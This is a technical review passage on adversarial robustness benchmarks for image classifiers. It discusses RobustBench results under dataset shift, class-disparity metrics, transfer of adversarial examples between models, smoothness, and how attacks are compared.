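These ImageNet comparisons measure accuracy without an attack. In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy on shifted data for 706 models. They took 103 of these from RobustBench: 66 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 19 CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 18 ImageNet models. They took 84 more from other published work and trained the remaining 519 themselves.

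The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are the usual corruptions, which apply to both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and each dataset also has four test sets of its own. Each corruption has five severities, so testing one model on shifted data takes 79 evaluations. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used the MM5 attack, which is about 32 times faster. On the original test images, its results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

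The study also includes six attacks that the models were not trained against. Two stay within ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits but use a larger budget or a different norm than in training. The other four change colours, move pixels, or limit the change by an estimate of how visible it is to people.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of robust accuracy under dataset shift | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
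| Mean loss under unfamiliar attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Predicted limit under dataset shift | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted limit under unfamiliar attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

Li and colleagues call this loss severe, while Croce and colleagues write that robustness is maintained under shift. Both report a strong correlation between robust accuracy on the original and the shifted data. The correlation reflects which models do better, so it can be strong even if all of them lose a lot of accuracy. For example, it would be perfect if every model lost exactly 20 points.

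In the study, the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model `Wong2020Fast` falls from 43.3% on the original images to 25.3% on shifted ones, and that of `Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16` falls from 70.7% to 44.4%. The second model is much better in both settings, but both models lose a large part of their robustness. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.70, so a model with ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images would have about seven more on the shifted ones.

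Li and colleagues also observe that more robust models lose more robust accuracy, and describe this as diminishing returns. The stronger of these two models does lose more in percentage points, 26 against 18, but it keeps a larger share of its original robust accuracy, 63% against 58%.

### Exceptions to the trend and a predicted ceiling

For most dataset shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy between models. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and two collections of unusual images. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker models from the CIFAR-10 analysis, the fit worsened for several of these shifts. Most of the models that did not fit the line were strong public models, the kind the Zoo contains.

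Gaussian noise lowers the robust accuracy of `Rade2021Helper_ddpm` by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. Three other RobustBench entries that use the same method don't have this problem, so the cause may be how this particular model was trained. Anyone who expects noisy images would need to test the specific checkpoint they plan to use.

The predicted limits in the table come from extending each fitted line to a robust accuracy of 100% on the original images. The line through the two models above gives 65% for CIFAR-10, close to the published 66%. On ImageNet with fog, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images would add about one point in fog.

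These limits depend on the trend continuing well beyond the data. The best ℓ∞ models in the study had robust accuracies of 71% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, and nobody knows whether the same lines would hold near 100%. Li and colleagues use the limits as a forecast for existing training methods, which is the best way to read them.

Common ways of improving robust accuracy mostly moved models along the line. Extra images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and from 35.9% to 42.6% on shifted images. The model's distance above the line grew by only 0.4 points, so the improvement under shift was about what one would predict from the gain on CIFAR-10.

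Robustness against unfamiliar attacks was harder to predict. Robust accuracy under the training threat model correlated well with robustness to other ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. But for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, it barely correlated with robustness to two of the other attacks, one of which shifts pixels sideways.

`Pang2020Boosting` and `Rice2020Overfitting` have nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (53.8% and 53.5% in this study), but they average 46.2% and 27.8% against the six unfamiliar attacks. The Pang model may really be more robust, but the attacks may also work poorly on it because its design keeps the logits close together. The comparison with AutoAttack covered only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so it cannot rule out either explanation.

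### Differences between classes

Class disparity is the difference in a model's robustness between classes. Papers often call this fairness, although the classes are categories such as cats, ships and trucks rather than groups of people. *GF-Score* cites earlier work by Philipp Benz and colleagues, who found that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points between classes.

Croce and colleagues measured disparity with the relative standard deviation (RSD). If $r_k$ is the robust accuracy on class *k*, and $\bar r$ is the mean over all *K* classes, then

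$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\bar r}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

They computed robust accuracy for each class on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a shortened attack that gave results within half a percentage point of the full evaluation on average. RSD fell as robust accuracy rose. The trend was strongly linear under ℓ∞, and RSD decreased similarly under ℓ2. They concluded that improving robustness reduces the disparity between classes.

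Classes with high clean accuracy generally also had high robust accuracy. Deer were an exception for the ℓ∞ models, whose accuracy on deer fell much more under attack than their clean accuracy would suggest. The ℓ2 models had no unusually large drop on deer, so the features that identify deer may be especially easy to disturb with small changes to many pixels.

RSD can fall even when the classes' robust accuracies have not moved closer together. Suppose one model has robust accuracies of 20%, 40% and 60% on three classes, and another has 45%, 70% and 95%. The gap between the best and worst class grows from 40 to 50 points, but RSD falls from 0.41 to 0.29 because the mean rises from 40% to 70%. If mean robust accuracy rises from 45% to 65% and the standard deviation stays the same, RSD falls by 31%.

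This problem disappears when two models have the same mean. Croce and colleagues found that MART, a training method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, produced a noticeably higher RSD than other methods with a robust accuracy of around 57%. Here the higher RSD indicates a wider spread, so the choice of training method can affect disparity without changing the average.

### Do more robust models treat classes less equally?

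*GF-Score* reaches the opposite conclusion from RobustBench. It examines 17 CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and five ImageNet ℓ∞ models from RobustBench, and finds that more robust models tend to have greater disparity. It runs no attacks. For each image *x* with correct class *y*, it computes

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Bigl\{\sigma(f(x))_y-\max_{j\neq y}\sigma(f(x))_j,\;0\Bigr\},$$

where σ converts the logits into values between 0 and 1. The score is zero for a misclassified image and otherwise grows with the model's margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. It is meant as a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction. Averaging it over the images of one class gives that class's score.

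The main measure of disparity, the Robustness Disparity Index (RDI), is the highest class score minus the lowest. A second measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference between the scores of pairs of classes, divided by twice the mean score, so like RSD it measures inequality relative to the mean.

The two measures point in different directions. The averages below are a calculation from *GF-Score*'s results for individual CIFAR-10 models, ranked by their robust accuracy on RobustBench:

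| | Five most robust models | Five least robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean range between classes (RDI) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Mean score of the worst class | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The more robust models have a wider gap between their best and worst classes (the range), but less inequality relative to the mean (the Gini coefficient). The same pattern holds at every step from the least to the most robust of the five ImageNet models, with the range rising from 1.126 to 1.231 and the Gini coefficient falling from 0.454 to 0.299.

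RobustBench and *GF-Score* therefore disagree mostly because they measure disparity differently. The worst class also scores about three times as high in the more robust CIFAR-10 models. For someone who needs a minimum level of robustness on every class, this worst-class score matters more than the range or the Gini coefficient.

*GF-Score*'s numbers have a further weakness, which is that they depend on confidence as well as robustness. Two ℓ2 models with nearly equal robust accuracy show how much this matters:

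| | `Wu2020Adversarial` | `Augustin2020Adversarial` |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 73.66% | 72.91% |
| Mean score | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Range between classes (RDI) | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.194 | 0.142 |

*GF-Score* describes the Wu model as the fairest of the 17 and the Augustin model as the most unequal. The Wu model classifies 88.51% of clean images correctly, but its mean score corresponds to a margin of only 0.08 out of a possible 1. The differences between classes must also be small when the margins are this small on every class. The Augustin model is the more equal of the two by the Gini coefficient, which corrects for the low mean.

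The same effect helps explain the trend that *GF-Score* reports between the range and the mean score. Both tend to grow when a model becomes more confident, even if its predictions stay the same. *GF-Score* fits a temperature, but this does not remove the effect, because the ranges reported for CIFAR-10 match the class scores from before that step. The paper acknowledges that its bound may be loose for poorly calibrated models, and many of the Zoo's robust models are poorly calibrated.

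The class rankings within each model are more informative because they compare classes on the same network. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten. *GF-Score* attributes this to the images, since cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive. The pattern appears across models trained with different methods, which supports that explanation, although several of the 17 come from the same papers and share much of their training recipe.

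## Transfer of adversarial examples between models

An adversarial example made to fool one model often fools others, even those with a different architecture, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. Researchers also use transfer to compare models, because two models misled by the same small change probably rely on some of the same patterns in the image.

### Source, target and transfer

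The attacker makes an adversarial example on the source model and tries it on the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts an example as transferring if it fools both models. Its main measure is the fooling rate, the share of examples that fool the target among those that fool the source.

Croce and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the altered images, which can disagree with the fooling rate, the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images that the target classifies correctly. On a standard source, all 100 attacks succeed, and 50 of the examples also fool the target. On a robust source, only 40 attacks succeed, 20 of which also fool the target, and the 60 failures fool neither model. The fooling rate is 50% in both cases, but the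 target's accuracy is 50% in the first and 80% in the second. Judged by the target's accuracy, a robust source can therefore look weak simply because attacks on it often fail.

Transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a trained model for a new task, is a different subject from the transfer of adversarial examples. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust models had higher average accuracy than standard ones on all 12 classification tasks when only a new final layer was trained. When the whole network was retrained, the robust models were more accurate on nine tasks, tied on one and were less accurate by under 0.2 points on two. Some of the paper's models are in the Model Zoo.

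### Transfer among the Zoo's models

Croce and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of the CIFAR-10 models and tested them on all the others. They used ten-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with the Zoo's usual budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. They also trained extra standard models, including a VGG19, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, with clean accuracies of 93% to 95%.

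| Source | Target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Strong, and about equal from every robust source |
| Standard | Robust | Strong, but slightly weaker than from robust sources |
| Standard | Standard | Strong |
| Robust | Standard | Weakest |

Transfer from robust to standard models was weakest for every robust source, with both attacks and under both threat models.

Even strong transfer can do only limited damage to a robust target. `Carmon2019Unlabeled` loses about 30 points of accuracy to attacks with full access to it, so examples made on another model are unlikely to lower its accuracy by more than that. A standard model can lose all its accuracy under the same perturbation budget, which makes the weak transfer from robust sources more surprising.

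### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some robust models are better sources of transferable adversarial examples than standard ones. They trained ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ2 budgets and used them to attack standard models of other architectures. Examples from models trained with a budget of up to 1/8 transferred slightly better than those from a standard model. Transfer peaked near a budget of 1/16 and declined as the budget grew further.

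The benefit was much larger when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error because both models must make the same mistake. Examples from the standard source model were largely ineffective, but those from a source model trained with a budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, 2021) ran a larger test on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 sources with ℓ2 training budgets from 0 to 5. They altered each of 1,000 images by up to 16/255 per pixel value, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of images that four standard target models assigned to that class. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP was trained to match images with text rather than to sort them into ImageNet's classes.

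| Source's training budget | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Against the convolutional targets, attacks succeeded most often when the source model was trained with a budget of about 0.1, although the best budget also depends on the loss that the attack optimizes. With cross-entropy, the loss RobustBench used, the source trained at 1 outperformed the one trained at 0.1 against eight of ten targets. Success fell at even higher budgets.

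Springer and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the patterns that each model uses. A standard network relies partly on small patterns that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. Different standard networks may use different ones, so a change that disturbs one network's patterns may miss another's. Slight adversarial training leads a network to rely on patterns that many networks share. Stronger training makes it ignore many of the small patterns, so an attack on it leaves them intact, and a standard target can still use them.

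They tested this explanation by altering one image until the source model's internal features for it resembled those for a second image, then checking whether the target model's features for the two images also matched. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With VGG16 as the target, the average similarity was 0.333 for the standard source, 0.528 for a source trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 for one trained with a budget of 5.

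### Whether the results conflict

| | Croce and colleagues | Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Springer and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source's training budget | Mostly ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2, several levels from 0 | ℓ2, 0 to 5 |
| Budget for the transferred examples | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
| Aim of the attack | Any error | Any error, or a chosen class | Mainly a chosen class |
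| Best sources against standard targets | Standard models | Training budget near 1/16 | Training budget near 0.1 for convolutional targets |

The CIFAR-10 results are compatible, because the RobustBench experiment included no slightly robust source models and so could not have shown their advantage. The Zoo's ℓ2 models are meant to withstand changes of 0.5, which is eight times the training budget that gave Springer and colleagues their best source models and well above the budget at which the benefit ended.

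In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a more recent ImageNet study, examples made on adversarially trained models lowered accuracy more than those made on standard models, whether the targets were robust or standard. Transfer was weakest from standard to robust models, which kept 48.09% accuracy. This is harder to reconcile with RobustBench, where transfer was weakest from robust to standard models.

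The size of the changes may explain part of this difference. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 16/255, twice RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 and four times its budget for ImageNet. Fooling a robust model generally requires changes to larger patterns in the image. Such changes may be too faint to affect a standard model under a small budget but could mislead most models under a large one. Testing this would require varying only the budget. Until then, it is unclear whether RobustBench's finding of weak transfer from robust to standard models holds at larger budgets.

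### Smoothness and robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's output changes as the image changes. For each of 256 images, they used PGD to search within 8/255 of the image for the two points between which the output changes fastest. The average over the images is the local Lipschitz constant:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,B(x_i)}\;\frac{\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert_1}{\lVert u-v\rVert_\infty}.$$

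Here *B*(*x*ᵢ) contains every image within ε = 8/255 of the test image *x*ᵢ. The numerator is the sum of the changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. A smaller constant means a smoother model.

Smoothness limits how much an attacker can change a model's logits. If the correct class's logit is *m* higher than the next-highest, an attacker has to change the two logits by at least *m* in total to reverse their order. The prediction is therefore safe if *m* is greater than ε times the true maximum rate of change around that image. With a difference of 2 and a budget of 8/255, the prediction is safe if that rate is below about 64. The measured constant cannot guarantee this for a particular image, because it is an average and PGD may miss the fastest change.

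The constant alone can be misleading, however, because multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes the constant ten times larger but, like temperature rescaling, leaves the model's robustness unchanged. Croce and colleagues therefore added an "angular" version, which first divides each output vector by its Euclidean length, so it measures only changes in the relative sizes of the outputs.

The distinction mattered when they measured the constant at intermediate layers of the WideResNet-28-10 models. The standard model was the least smooth at every layer. The two most robust models, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, were the smoothest at the output but among the least smooth in the middle layers. Both use the Swish activation function instead of the more common ReLU, which may affect the scale of their internal values. In the angular version, all the robust models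 had constants of the same order of magnitude at every layer.

Across a larger set of ℓ∞ models with different architectures, smoother outputs clearly correlated with higher robust accuracy. Output scale may explain part of this correlation, since many of the Zoo's robust models are underconfident and so have small differences between their logits.

### Images on which robust models disagree

Transfer between robust models suggests that they use some of the same patterns, but these may not be the ones people use. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, Itay Reznik and colleagues generated images that robust ImageNet models classify differently, then asked people to classify them.

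One experiment used four models trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L). For each image, the researchers chose two of the models and assigned each a different class, such as lion and race car. They generated the images with BigGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures, and searched for an input whose picture each model would confidently place in its assigned class. The search needed only the models' output probabilities. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

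Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes, and ten people saw each image. On the images designed to make two models disagree, the four models' classifications matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the models stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

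The average is 50% by design, because the two models always disagree and every answer matches exactly one of them. Only the differences between models are informative, and no model did much better than the others. When simulated judgments followed one model's preferences, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

Reznik and colleagues used RobustBench models to run a test without this constraint. They started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet ℓ∞ models in February 2025 and excluded seven that were not independent of the models used to make the images. These were the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L themselves, their smaller "B" versions, and three models built on the ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L checkpoints (two from MeanSparse and one from MixedNUTS). An image designed to fool one model may also fool closely related models, so including these seven could have made agreement with people look worse than it generally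 is.

The remaining 17 models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, while two of the models agreed 67.2% of the time. This is better evidence of a general mismatch than the results for the original four models, but the images were chosen because robust models disagree on them, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

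More robust models were not significantly closer to human judgments, but with only 17 models, the experiment could have missed even a moderate correlation. It also included no standard models, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings models closer to people. Earlier work by Tal Golan and colleagues suggests that adversarial training can do this. When they compared robust and standard models on small images, including CIFAR-10 pictures, people tended to agree with the robust model over the standard one. Robust training constrains a model's predictions only near its training images, so it can remove some errors that people would not make, but it need not give the model human category boundaries elsewhere.

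### The Zoo as a test set for attacks

Researchers can also use the Zoo's models to compare attacks. Before RobustBench, they commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on two robust models per dataset, one by Madry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. On the leaderboard for the Madry CIFAR-10 model, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images, and the second and third differed by 0.04 points. Such small gaps give little reason to expect the same ranking on another model, and years of testing on the same two models could favor attacks tuned to those models. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks on many models.

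In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, from RobustBench and the models' original sources. They used attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, whereas AutoAttack checks whether an attack succeeds within a fixed budget. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, which they plot as a curve.

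They used 17 of the models to choose a combination of attacks and tested it on the other 13, with 1,000 images per model. They measured cost in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model for an image. The table compares the combination, at 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
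| Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack at the reference budget | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The new combination has its clearest advantage under ℓ2, but none of the 13 held-out models was trained for ℓ2. The largest gain was on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞, whose ℓ2 robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. On the four CIFAR-10 models in the study that were trained for ℓ2, the robust accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most 0.1 points. RobustBench ranks models under the threat model they were trained for, so these results give little reason to doubt its ℓ2 scores. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and needed at most 6,691 queries per image on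 the held-out models.

The curves also show how much a ranking can depend on the chosen budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models swap order under ℓ∞ above the reference budget.

The combination performed almost equally well on the models used to choose it and on the held-out models, which suggests that it was not tuned to particular models. However, nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same papers or code collections as models in the first group, so this is a weaker test than 13 unrelated models would be. The combination also relies entirely on gradients, with no equivalent of AutoAttack's Square Attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a model whose gradients are uninformative.
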